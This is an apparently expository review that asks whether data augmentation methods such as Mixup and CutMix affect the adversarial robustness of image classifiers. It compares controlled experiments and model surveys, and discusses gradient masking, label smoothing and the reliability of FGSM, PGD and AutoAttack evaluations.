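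Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that networks trained with classical augmentation alone were much more robust than networks trained with no augmentation. When Mixup, Manifold Mixup or CutMix was added to classical augmentation, the improvement over no augmentation was only slight. They concluded that the newer methods improve robustness only in combination with classical augmentation, which is true relative to a network with no augmentation. But few developers train without flips and crops, so for most of them the relevant baseline is classical augmentation alone. The summary is coarse, but it suggests that mixing reduced the gain from classical augmentation.

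### Decision-function roughness and augmentation spuriousness

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used two further measures to investigate why some augmentations make models vulnerable. Decision-function roughness is the average share of random points around a test image at which the model changes its answer:

r = (1/s) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(yᵢⱼ)].

Here s is the number of test images, yᵢ₁ to yᵢₙ are random points at distance exactly ε from image xᵢ, and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Sampling only at that distance is almost equivalent to sampling the whole ball, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a ball with 99% of the radius has less than a trillionth of the volume.

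On both datasets, rougher models failed more often under attack. More Mixup made models rougher, but the amount of classical augmentation made little difference. Roughness is a poor estimate of how often an attacker succeeds. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the prediction changed at only about 0.3% to 1% of random points, even though PGD fooled most of the models on most images. But gradient masking cannot distort roughness, because measuring it uses no gradients. Since roughness ranks the augmentations much as PGD does, the gap between Mixup and classical augmentation is unlikely to come only from a failure of the gradient attack.

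Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues treat rough decision functions as a cause of vulnerability. The correlation cannot establish causation, because both measures depend on how close test images lie to a decision boundary. There is also contrary evidence about Mixup. Yoo and Yoon cite earlier work in which it widened the space between samples with different labels, and wider spacing tends to accompany robustness.

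Augmentation spuriousness is the share of augmented training images that resemble images with mainly non-robust features more closely than any others in the comparison. To measure it, the researchers took 10,000 augmented images and 10,000 from each of two published sets of modified CIFAR-10 images, one built to contain mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust ones. They passed all the images through a pretrained network, reduced the activations to 100 numbers per image and found each augmented image's nearest neighbour.

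| Augmentation | Nearest neighbour is another augmented image | In the robust set | In the non-robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 77.8% | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Cutout | 61.8% | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| Diffusion images | 43.4% | 17.7% | 38.8% |
| Mixup | 27.5% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CutMix | 16.2% | 30.1% | 53.7% |

Mixup and CutMix, which produced the most vulnerable models of these five, were closest to the non-robust set. Adding classical augmentation reduced the share of Mixup images whose nearest neighbour was in that set from 52.8% to 9.3%. But the measure depends heavily on how often augmented images resemble each other, which has no obvious connection with robustness. Among images whose nearest neighbour was in one of the two feature sets, the robust set's share was 40% for classical augmentation, 36% for CutMix and 26% for Cutout. CutMix therefore looks better than Cutout on this measure,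 although it damaged robustness far more. Diffusion images were also nearer to the non-robust set than Cutout images were, yet did no more harm. The evidence that spurious features explain the loss of robustness is therefore weak.

### Training settings and attack budgets

Both studies changed the augmentation but kept the network, training length and optimiser settings fixed. Augmentation must therefore have caused any difference between models that is larger than the variation between seeds. The difference might be larger or smaller under other settings, and the settings used did not suit every method equally.

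One example is weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. In CIFAR-10 tests by Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, Mixup had an error of 4.24% with a weight decay of 0.0001 and 4.68% with 0.0005. Ordinary training did better with the higher value, with an error of 5.18% against 5.53%. Both later studies used 0.0005 throughout. Mixup also benefits more than ordinary training from extra epochs. On ImageNet, it lowered the error of a ResNet-50 by 0.2 points after 90 epochs and by 1.5 points after 200. These figures are for clean images, so they do not show whether better settings would also have made the Mixup models more robust.

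The small perturbation budgets are a more serious limitation. Every CIFAR-10 model in the 2024 study misclassified roughly 98% or more of the attacked images at 4/255, and more than 99% at 8/255. The choice of augmentation therefore matters only against an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most one or two levels. The main ℓ2 budget, 0.1, is just as restrictive, since it allows changes of one level each to only about 650 of an image's 3,072 values.

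At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the 100-step attack again defeated nearly every model. In Yoo and Yoon's experiments, networks trained with AugMix, RandAugment or PixMix kept between 24% and 35% accuracy at that budget under PGD with at most 20 steps. The two sets of experiments used different augmentations, but such a large gap suggests that the shorter attack missed many adversarial examples.

### Mixup and AugMix on ImageNet

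The CIFAR experiments are also limited by their small images and single type of attack. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) avoided both limitations in *Robust ART*. They trained six networks on ImageNet with and without Mixup, and with and without AugMix, leaving everything else unchanged. Four of the networks were convolutional, and the others were a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, two newer designs that process an image as a grid of patches. All six were also trained with crops, flips and colour changes, so the comparison matches what most developers would face.

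The researchers used nine attacks, including AutoAttack, and counted an image as robust only if the model withstood all of them. In most cases augmentation lowered this worst-case robustness, but it usually improved robustness to natural corruptions such as blur and bad weather. For example, AugMix raised the corruption-robustness score of a ResNet-50 from 41.4 to 44.3 and that of the MLP-Mixer from 26.6 to 40.3.

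Like attack success rates, the worst-case score is flawed because it covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a gain in clean accuracy can lower it. With the basic recipe, the vision transformer had 66.7% clean accuracy and a worst-case score of 22.3%. With a recipe that added Mixup, automatically chosen image operations and other changes, it had 75.1% and 18.7%. Multiplying each score by the clean accuracy gives robust accuracies of 14.8% and 14.0%, which reduces the gap from 3.6 points to 0.8. The same flaw may explain some of the harm that Tang and colleagues attribute to augmentation.

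Those scores are for the smallest budgets (0.5/255 under ℓ∞). At the next ℓ∞ budget, 2/255, both versions scored below 0.1%. The results on larger images and a wider range of attacks thus point in the same direction as the CIFAR results for mixing augmentation, but again only for very weak attacks.

### Results from 2026

*S²-FracMix* (2026) compares six mixing methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100. Among these methods, clean accuracy was a good guide to accuracy under FGSM: the two rankings differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair, whose clean accuracies were 0.06 points apart. However, methods with similar clean accuracy could differ widely under FGSM. CutMix had 79.5% clean accuracy and 11.8% under FGSM, while PuzzleMix, which selects the parts of each image to combine, had 80.0% and 19.5%. Clean accuracy may be a less reliable guide for stronger attacks, because in the 2017 results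 a large advantage under FGSM almost vanished after ten steps.

In *AGVBench*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 augmentation and label-softening methods on networks that identify people from infrared images of the veins in their hands. On the TJU600 palm dataset, Mixup raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 85.6% to 93.9% but lowered its accuracy under PGD from 30.5% to 4.9%. This agrees with the 2020 finding, which came from a very different kind of image.

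Li and colleagues suggest that Mixup's soft labels make models fragile because they blur the boundaries between classes. Their own results count against this explanation, because they show that soft labels alone are not enough to make a model fragile. Label smoothing also softens the labels, by moving a little probability from the correct class to the others, and it gave 94.9% clean accuracy and 70.4% under PGD. Tang and colleagues likewise found that label smoothing usually improved robustness.

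The benchmark also includes close matches among methods that alter one image at a time:

| Augmentation | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.55% | 30.45% | 80.33% | 39.68% |
| Random noise | 85.17% | 49.55% | 81.28% | 48.07% |
| KeepAugment | 85.17% | 26.60% | 81.88% | 36.47% |
| Cutout | 87.38% | 16.05% | 81.38% | 14.42% |
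| RandomErasing | 87.37% | 40.82% | 82.92% | 36.22% |
| TrivialAugment | 89.23% | 42.12% | 86.45% | 4.55% |

Cutout and RandomErasing both remove part of an image, and on ResNet-18 their clean accuracies differ by only 0.01 points, but RandomErasing is almost 25 points more accurate under PGD. It is also well ahead on MobileNetV2, a smaller network, so the difference is probably not due to chance, although the benchmark gives no error ranges. KeepAugment, which leaves the most informative part of an image unaltered, has exactly the same clean accuracy as random noise but is 23 points less robust.

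The budget was 0.2/255, a fifth of one pixel level, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. Even so, three of the seven benchmark networks had almost no accuracy under PGD when trained without augmentation.

How well clean accuracy predicts robustness also depends on the network. Across the 15 single-image methods and the unaugmented baseline, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD is about 0.57 for ResNet-18 and −0.27 for MobileNetV2, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each image, gives the highest clean accuracy on both networks. Among the 16 options, it produces the second most robust ResNet-18 but the third least robust MobileNetV2.

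## Surveys of published models

Outside controlled experiments, a developer usually starts with downloadable models and a table of their clean accuracies. Surveys apply the same attacks to many such models, so they can directly test whether models with higher clean accuracy are also more robust, although the models differ in several ways at once.

### One network, 48 training methods

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, removed two of those differences. All 48 of their models are ResNet-50 networks, and none learned from images outside ImageNet. Twelve rely on a particular augmentation method, 15 come from a single series of adversarial training runs, and 10 follow newer general-purpose recipes. The rest include an ordinary baseline and networks that first learned from unlabelled images. The attack was PGD with 40 steps and an ℓ∞ budget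 of 0.5/255. Seven of the models show the pattern:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | 76.15% | 18.39% |
| PRIME | 76.91% | 30.82% |
| NoisyMix | 77.05% | 50.70% |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.36% | 22.28% |
| AugMix | 77.53% | 30.96% |
| timm A2 | 79.80% | 27.03% |
| torchvision V2 | 80.34% | 39.90% |

PRIME applies random changes to an image's colours, geometry and frequency content. NoisyMix mixes examples, adds random noise and penalises inconsistent predictions. The last two rows show complete recipes from the software libraries timm and torchvision, which combine Mixup, CutMix and other augmentation with longer training and changes to the loss.

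PixMix is 0.3 points more accurate than NoisyMix on clean images (about 155 of the 50,000 test images) but 28 points less accurate under attack (more than 14,000 images). Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the 28-point gap. Accuracy under attack changed by less than one point when a PixMix network was trained for 180 epochs instead of 90, and it differed by less than one point between two ordinary networks. The PixMix network trained for longer scored 78.09% on clean images and 23.02% under attack, and the second ordinary network scored 75.81% and 18.88%.

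Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD across the 48 models. Clean accuracy was a good guide to most of their other tests, which used newly collected photographs, corrupted images, sketches and paintings, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A developer who has seen the most accurate model also perform best in bad weather or on unusual pictures therefore has no reason to expect it to perform best under attack.

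Among the 33 models without adversarial training, choosing by clean accuracy would have worked fairly well. Torchvision V2 had the highest clean accuracy, and only three others were more accurate under attack: NoisyMix, a network trained on noisy images (48.3%), and one that combined DeepAugment with AugMix (40.4%). Ignoring adversarially trained models would have sacrificed more robustness. The most robust of all 48 models was trained against attacks of 1/255 and had 66.4% accuracy under PGD and 72.0% on clean images.

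Adversarial training against such a weak attack can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. The 15 runs in the series differed only in the attack, and one had a budget of zero, which is ordinary training. Compared with that run, training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.03 lowered clean accuracy from 75.81% to 75.77% and raised accuracy under PGD from 18.9% to 40.1%. The clean accuracies of these two networks are closer than those of PixMix and NoisyMix, and the cause of their difference in robustness is much clearer.

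The survey's main aim was to find a property of a network that predicts how well it handles unfamiliar or adversarial images. One candidate, a preference for shape over texture, did not track accuracy under PGD among the models without adversarial training. Another, the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps when a filter removes fine detail from the images, tracked it moderately, as one would expect if attacks work mainly through fine detail. Much of the variation remains unexplained, though. AugMix and NoisyMix keep 74% and 75% of their clean accuracy, but their accuracy under attack differs by 20 points.

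These results call for caution because the survey used only one attack, with a budget of only half a pixel level. The printed step size, 2/255, is also four times the whole budget, so each step moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to one edge of the permitted range, and the attack never tests the values in between. This may matter little at such a small budget, where the loss is probably close to linear, or the step size may be a misprint. A better search might lower some scores more than others.

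The choice of budget can also change a survey's conclusions. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier benchmarks that disagreed about whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. It attributes the conflict to different perturbation budgets and recommends plotting accuracy over a range of budgets instead of reporting it at only one. In the series of adversarial training runs, for example, the network trained against attacks of 8/255 kept only 52.6% accuracy at 0.5/255, nearly 14 points less than the one trained against 1/255. This doesn't imply that it would also do worse against an attack of 8/255.

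### How pooling changes the correlation

The absence of a correlation across all 48 models hides different patterns within the pool. The published scores of Gavrikov and Keuper give these rank correlations between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD:

| Models | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Particular augmentation methods | 12 | 0.02 |
| All models without adversarial training | 33 | 0.48 |
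| Adversarial training series | 15 | −0.44 |

The 12 augmentation models bear most directly on whether clean accuracy can guide a choice between augmentation methods, and among them it gives no guidance. With so few models, though, the true correlation could be moderately positive or negative. Adding the newer recipes and the networks pretrained on unlabelled images produces a positive correlation, largely because the newer recipes do fairly well on both measures. In the adversarial training series the correlation is negative, since stronger attacks during training lower clean accuracy and, up to a point, raise robustness. The two trends roughly cancel when all the groups are combined.

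A much larger survey found a positive correlation. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine measures. These were clean accuracy, robustness to attacks, robustness to corruptions, robustness to unfamiliar image styles, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), balance between classes, attention to the object instead of the background, preference for shape over texture, and size. Their score for robustness to attacks is

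AR = √((A_FGSM / A) · (A_PGD / A)),

where A is clean accuracy and the other two terms are accuracies under FGSM and ten-step PGD at 8/255. A score of 0.5 means that a model keeps about half of its clean accuracy. Across the pool, the rank correlation between A and AR was 0.44. Dividing by A prevents a model from scoring well just because it starts with more correct answers, so the correlation is not an automatic result of the definition.

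The correlation between clean accuracy and robustness depends on which models are in the pool. The 326 models span more than a decade of designs and range from about 1 million to almost 900 million parameters, and some were trained on far more images than others. AlexNet, from 2012, has 57% clean accuracy and a robustness score of 0.04, while MViTv2-L, a large transformer from 2022, has 85% and 0.44. Pairs like this raise the correlation but are little help in comparing two models of the same generation. BiT ResNet-152x2, a large convolutional network, also has 85% clean accuracy, but its robustness score is 0.04, the same as AlexNet's.

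Hesse and colleagues present the positive correlation between accuracy and robustness as evidence against the hypothesis of Tsipras and colleagues that the two conflict. But their comparison of 11 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design fits that hypothesis. The adversarially trained group had an average clean accuracy of 74% and a robustness score of 0.52, compared with 82% and 0.12 for the ordinary group. Better designs and more data can improve both measures over the years even if making any one design more robust lowers its accuracy.

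Pooling has the same effect on the correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions. The correlation was 0.01 across all 326 models, but negative among convolutional networks and positive among transformers. Liu and colleagues compared 55 ImageNet models and found that, with the architecture held fixed, adversarial training improved robustness to attacks but reduced accuracy on most kinds of natural variation. A correlation from a mixed pool is therefore useful for choosing a model from that pool, but a poor guide for choosing between sets of weights for one architecture, such as ResNet-50.

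### The A1, A2 and A3 recipes

The survey by Hesse and colleagues also contains what looks like a striking success for training without adversarial examples. The recipes A1, A2 and A3 from the timm library combine Mixup, CutMix and randomly chosen image operations with a different loss and optimiser. They differ mainly in length. The survey compared them with ordinary training on 19 architectures, and later repeated the robustness test with AutoAttack:

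| Training | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Score under FGSM and PGD | Score under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | varies | 79% | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A1 | 600 | 80% | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 300 | 80% | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 100 | 78% | 0.32 | 0.05 |

Under FGSM and PGD, A1 models kept almost half of their clean accuracy, about four times the share that ordinary models kept. Hesse and colleagues suggested that the improved A1 training moves decision boundaries further from the data. Under AutoAttack, the difference in the share kept shrank from 0.35 to 0.02, and A1 models classified about 4% of all test images correctly, compared with a little over 2% for ordinary models.

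Hesse and colleagues conclude that almost none of their findings would change under AutoAttack. They are right about which group scores higher, since all three recipes still beat ordinary training by statistically significant margins. The exceptions they name are two other comparisons, in which models trained partly on unlabelled images lost their advantage entirely. For a developer who expects attacks, however, the size of the difference matters more than its direction, and by that measure the recipes' advantage has largely disappeared. A model that withstands attacks on nearly half of the images might be worth deploying with other safeguards, while one that withstands them on 4% offers practically no protection.

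The two tests probably used different perturbation budgets. Adversarially trained models scored 0.68 under AutoAttack and only 0.52 under FGSM and PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger test. A smaller budget for AutoAttack would explain this. It would also make the result for A1 worse, because the models would have collapsed under smaller perturbations than those they had seemed to resist.

The ResNet-50 results of Gavrikov and Keuper provide an independent check on the score of 0.55 that Hesse and colleagues list for an A1 ResNet-50 at 8/255. Gavrikov and Keuper's A1 network has the same clean accuracy and kept 27.7% accuracy at 0.5/255, which is 0.35 of its clean accuracy. Every perturbation within 0.5/255 is also within 8/255, so the network's true score at 8/255 can be no higher than 0.35. If both surveys tested the same published weights, as seems likely, the score of 0.55 is too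 high by at least 0.2.

The ranking of the models also changes. In the 326-model survey, the A1 network scores higher (0.55) than an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 64% clean accuracy (0.36). Gavrikov and Keuper tested what appears to be the same adversarially trained network, and it kept 61.2% accuracy, more than twice A1's.

Gradient masking could produce such inflated scores, as could a fault in how the survey prepared images for some models. The survey reports that A1 models keep only 6% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, against 50% for ordinary models. Gavrikov and Keuper found the opposite for ResNet-50, with 50.9% accuracy on corrupted images after A1 training and 41.1% after ordinary training. The larger survey also has odd results for two ordinarily trained networks of one family, RegNet-Y 4GF and 8GF. Their clean accuracies are 79% and 80%, but the 4GF model scores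 0.02 on corruptions and 0.17 under attack, while the 8GF model scores 0.57 and 0.03.

It is hard to see why neighbouring sizes of one design would differ so much in both respects. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that inconsistent image preparation has made earlier robustness results impossible to compare, and a similar problem may have affected these results. If so, it could also explain part of the negative correlation between corruption and attack robustness among convolutional networks.

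### How AutoAttack changes the overall ranking

Hesse and colleagues combine their nine measures into one score, the weighted mean of how many standard deviations a model lies above or below the average on each measure. With FGSM and PGD as the robustness test, the five highest-scoring models have clean accuracies of 85% to 88% and robustness scores of 0.21 to 0.28, and none was adversarially trained. With AutoAttack, the five highest-scoring models were all adversarially trained. They have clean accuracies of 73% to 77% and keep 66% to 74% of that accuracy under attack.

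Part of this reversal comes from how the overall score is calculated. Nearly all models without adversarial training fail under AutoAttack, so the average robustness score drops from 0.20 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. A model that scores 0.72 then lies more than 20 standard deviations above the average, and robustness makes up most of its overall score despite having a weight of only one eighteenth. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that AutoAttack does not suit their benchmark, which is reasonable for a general ranking of model quality. A different weighting would also reduce the effect.

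But the collapse is not an artefact of the scoring, and it means that few of the 326 models offer meaningful resistance to a strong attack. FGSM and PGD spread the others over a wide range of scores, which a developer could easily mistake for a range of useful robustness. The two tests agree only partly on the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.64.

### Adversarially trained models on leaderboards

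Among models that do resist AutoAttack, clean accuracy becomes a more useful piece of information, though still an incomplete one. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboards of Croce and colleagues and compared their clean accuracies with those of ordinary models. The clean ranges in this table follow from the gaps that he reports:

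| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy, mean (range) | AutoAttack accuracy, mean | Most robust model, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% (44.7–95.2%) | 53.4% | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% (88.0–95.7%) | 76.4% | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% (53.8–85.2%) | 32.1% | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% (52.9–81.5%) | 46.7% | 78.8% / 62.1% |

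On every leaderboard, the ten most robust models have a higher average clean accuracy than the full set of entries. The averages are 93.7% and 87.5% for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, and 77.9% and 73.1% for ImageNet. Pooling entries from several years again contributes to the gap, since later entries tend to be more accurate. The average clean accuracy of the ImageNet entries rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Some of the CIFAR models also used extra training data.

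The most accurate model is not the most robust one on any of the four leaderboards. The two differ in clean accuracy by only 0.2 points on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ2 attacks, but by 10 points on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks. Selecting adversarially trained models by clean accuracy would usually avoid the least robust entries but would still miss the most robust.

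Bunzel also estimated how much clean accuracy the robust models lose. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture, the average loss was 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 models tested against ℓ2 attacks, 7.6 for those tested against ℓ∞ attacks, 17.5 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. The CIFAR figures are rough because many of the larger networks have no published results for ordinary training, so he substituted related designs. With exact matches only, the loss for CIFAR-100 fell to 14.0 points. All 30 ImageNet models had exact matches.

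These losses are far larger than any difference between the augmentation methods in most of the controlled experiments, so choosing models by clean accuracy would mean rejecting nearly all of these models in favour of ordinary ones. The ResNet-50 series gained robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but only against very small perturbations. Training with a perturbation budget of 4/255 instead of zero lowered clean accuracy from 75.8% to 63.9%.

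### Why surveys cannot isolate augmentation

None of these surveys can establish that augmentation caused a particular gap. The ResNet-50 survey comes closest because it fixes the architecture and the dataset, but its models still differ in training length, loss function and optimiser. Training MoCo v3, a method that learns from unlabelled images, for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised clean accuracy from 68.9% to 74.6% and accuracy under PGD from 24.6% to 27.8%. The A1 and A1H recipes both reach 80.10% clean accuracy, but their accuracy under PGD is 27.7% and 36.1% respectively. Both recipes use Mixup and CutMix, so the presence of mixing augmentation alone does not explain the difference.

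Published models are also not independent samples. The A1, A2 and A3 versions of 19 architectures supply 57 of the 326 models in the larger survey, so one unusual feature of these recipes can influence the whole correlation, and ordinary significance tests will overstate the evidence. Hesse and colleagues also deliberately included popular models and models with high ImageNet accuracy, and developers seldom publish weights that did poorly on clean images. Having few inaccurate models in the pool can make clean accuracy look like a weaker guide than it would be among all the models someone might train.

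Surveys can still suggest which part of training to test. In the ResNet-50 survey, the two most robust models without adversarial training both used random noise. One was NoisyMix and the other had only 67.2% clean accuracy, so they did not share high clean accuracy. NoisyMix changes several things besides the noise, and a survey cannot separate their effects. The palm-vein benchmark did isolate noise and found that adding it improved accuracy under PGD, though the attack was even weaker.

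## Re-testing with stronger attacks

Nearly every model trained without adversarial examples fails completely at the perturbation budgets that benchmarks use. If one such model appears to resist attack better than another, either the budget was very small or the attack was weak. This objection applies to most of the differences in robustness between augmentation methods.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured the collapse with AutoAttack, averaging five training runs for each network:

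| Ordinary training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.67% | 39.15% | 6.46% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 93.55% | 37.51% | 5.62% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 70.90% | 14.42% | 1.82% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 73.72% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Going by these figures, augmentation could make a visible difference on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, a small one at 2/255 and none at 4/255 or above. The bird classifier fails at the smallest change an image file can store, perhaps partly because its larger images give an attacker 49 times as many values to modify. If a network without adversarial training seems to keep 50% accuracy at 8/255, the attack most likely failed.

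### Gradient masking

A gradient attack works only if following the gradient of the loss leads to an input that the model gets wrong. Gradient masking makes the gradient a poor guide, but the adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes two common causes, which are operations that have no usable gradient and randomness at test time that keeps changing the gradient.

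Masking can also arise by accident when a model is very confident. A classifier computes a score called a logit, zᵢ, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the input is

∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ, summed over the wrong classes.

If p_y is very close to 1, every coefficient is close to zero, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the image counts as robust. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) lists this as one of three superficial reasons why attacks fail.

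Soft labels prevent such extreme confidence but can mask gradients in another way. Label smoothing of strength α over K classes sets the target probability to 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each of the others. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed that the loss is then lowest at a finite gap between the correct class's logit and the others. With ten classes and α = 0.9, the targets are 0.19 and 0.09, so the best gap is ln(0.19/0.09) ≈ 0.75. In their networks, logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.08 to 0.7 with it.

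*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argued that smoothing also brings the gradients of the logits closer together, so an attacker needs a larger step. The argument is incomplete because smoothing also narrows the gap between the logits that the attacker has to close. If the gradient differences and the logit gap shrink by the same factor, the smallest successful perturbation stays the same. Small gradients alone do not stop PGD under an ℓ∞ budget, since it uses only their signs. For PGD to fail, the gradient must point in an unhelpful direction. Fu and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their experiments but could not explain why smoothing has this effect.

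### The label-smoothing case study

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Guidance Through Surrogate* by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used a low-compute form of adversarial training that adds a large random shift to each image and then takes one FGSM step. Without label smoothing, the network had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Raising the smoothing strength to 0.75, with no other changes, increased its accuracy under the same attack to about 75%.

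To test whether this robustness was real, they designed a guided attack, which uses a second network with useful gradients to choose its direction. At each step, it pushes the target's output away from its original answer and towards the second network's output on the same altered image. On a larger network trained the same way, accuracy was 74.5% under 20-step PGD but 29.7% under 50 steps of the guided attack. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding accuracies were 41.2% and 1.6%. Multi-step adversarial training largely removed the masking. With smoothing of 0.5, a network trained this way scored 47.5% under 20-step PGD and 44.7% under the guided attack.

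The experiments of Fu and colleagues are closer to ordinary practice, since they used no adversarial training with label smoothing. They compared a smoothed WideResNet (α = 0.9) with an adversarially trained one, again at 8/255:

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
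| PGD, 18 restarts with varied target classes | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| PGD with adaptive step size | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD, 20 restarts from varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD images made on an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

A developer who relied on 20-step PGD would choose the smoothed network, which seems better on both measures but has almost no robustness. The palm-vein benchmark's score of 70.4% for label smoothing under PGD therefore needs a stronger test before it counts as evidence that soft labels are harmless. Tang and colleagues found that label smoothing helped in tests that included AutoAttack, so part of the effect may be real for very small perturbations.

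Mixup and CutMix also use soft labels and could mask gradients in the same way. The effect is probably weaker, because label smoothing softens every label, while Mixup and CutMix keep labels nearly hard for images that are almost unmixed. Naseer and colleagues also tested Mixup-Inference, a defence that blends each input with other images before classifying it. Their attack removed much of the defence's apparent benefit, even though they hadn't adapted it to the blending.

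### Why single-step attacks fail first

Because FGSM takes only one step, a small irregularity near the original image can send it the wrong way. Suppose an attacker may change one input value by up to 1 in either direction, and the correct class starts with a lead of 1. Moving right lowers the lead to 0.9 after a distance of 0.1, but then raises it to 2. Moving left raises the lead to 1.1 after a distance of 0.1, but then lowers it to −1, where the model answers wrongly. FGSM moves right, because the lead falls in that direction at first, and misses the error on the left.

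FGSM moves right and fails, ending with a lead of 2. PGD with small steps also fails if it starts at the original value, but it succeeds from the 45% of random starting points that lie beyond the small bump on the left. Ten random starts would all fail about 0.25% of the time.

Several claims about augmentation are nevertheless based on FGSM alone. Yun and colleagues used it to conclude that CutMix makes ImageNet models more robust than Mixup or Cutout does. *SaliencyMix* (2020), which chooses the pasted patch by its visual importance, used it to report a gain of 1.96 points over CutMix. *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation for Classification* (2021) used grey-box and black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not know the network's weights. These attacks can miss weaknesses that a white-box attacker would find.

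### AutoAttack and the DLR loss

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune an attack for each model. It has four parts:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which starts with a step of twice the budget, halves it when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
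- Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also for nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random changes to an image and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The basic DLR loss is

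DLR = −(z_y − max other logit) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. It is positive only when the model answers wrongly. The targeted version replaces the largest other logit with that of the chosen class and adjusts the denominator.

If the logits are 8, 5 and 1 and the first class is correct, DLR is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 1) = −3/7. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the model's predictions, and DLR is still −300/700 = −3/7. But the factor 1 − p_y in the cross-entropy gradient falls from about 0.05 to about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹³⁰. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the factor to zero.

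AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, gave lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 models, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 defence had 81.3% clean accuracy and 79.7% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, but 40.2% under the full ensemble. Dividing its logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective against it. Another defence had 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss.

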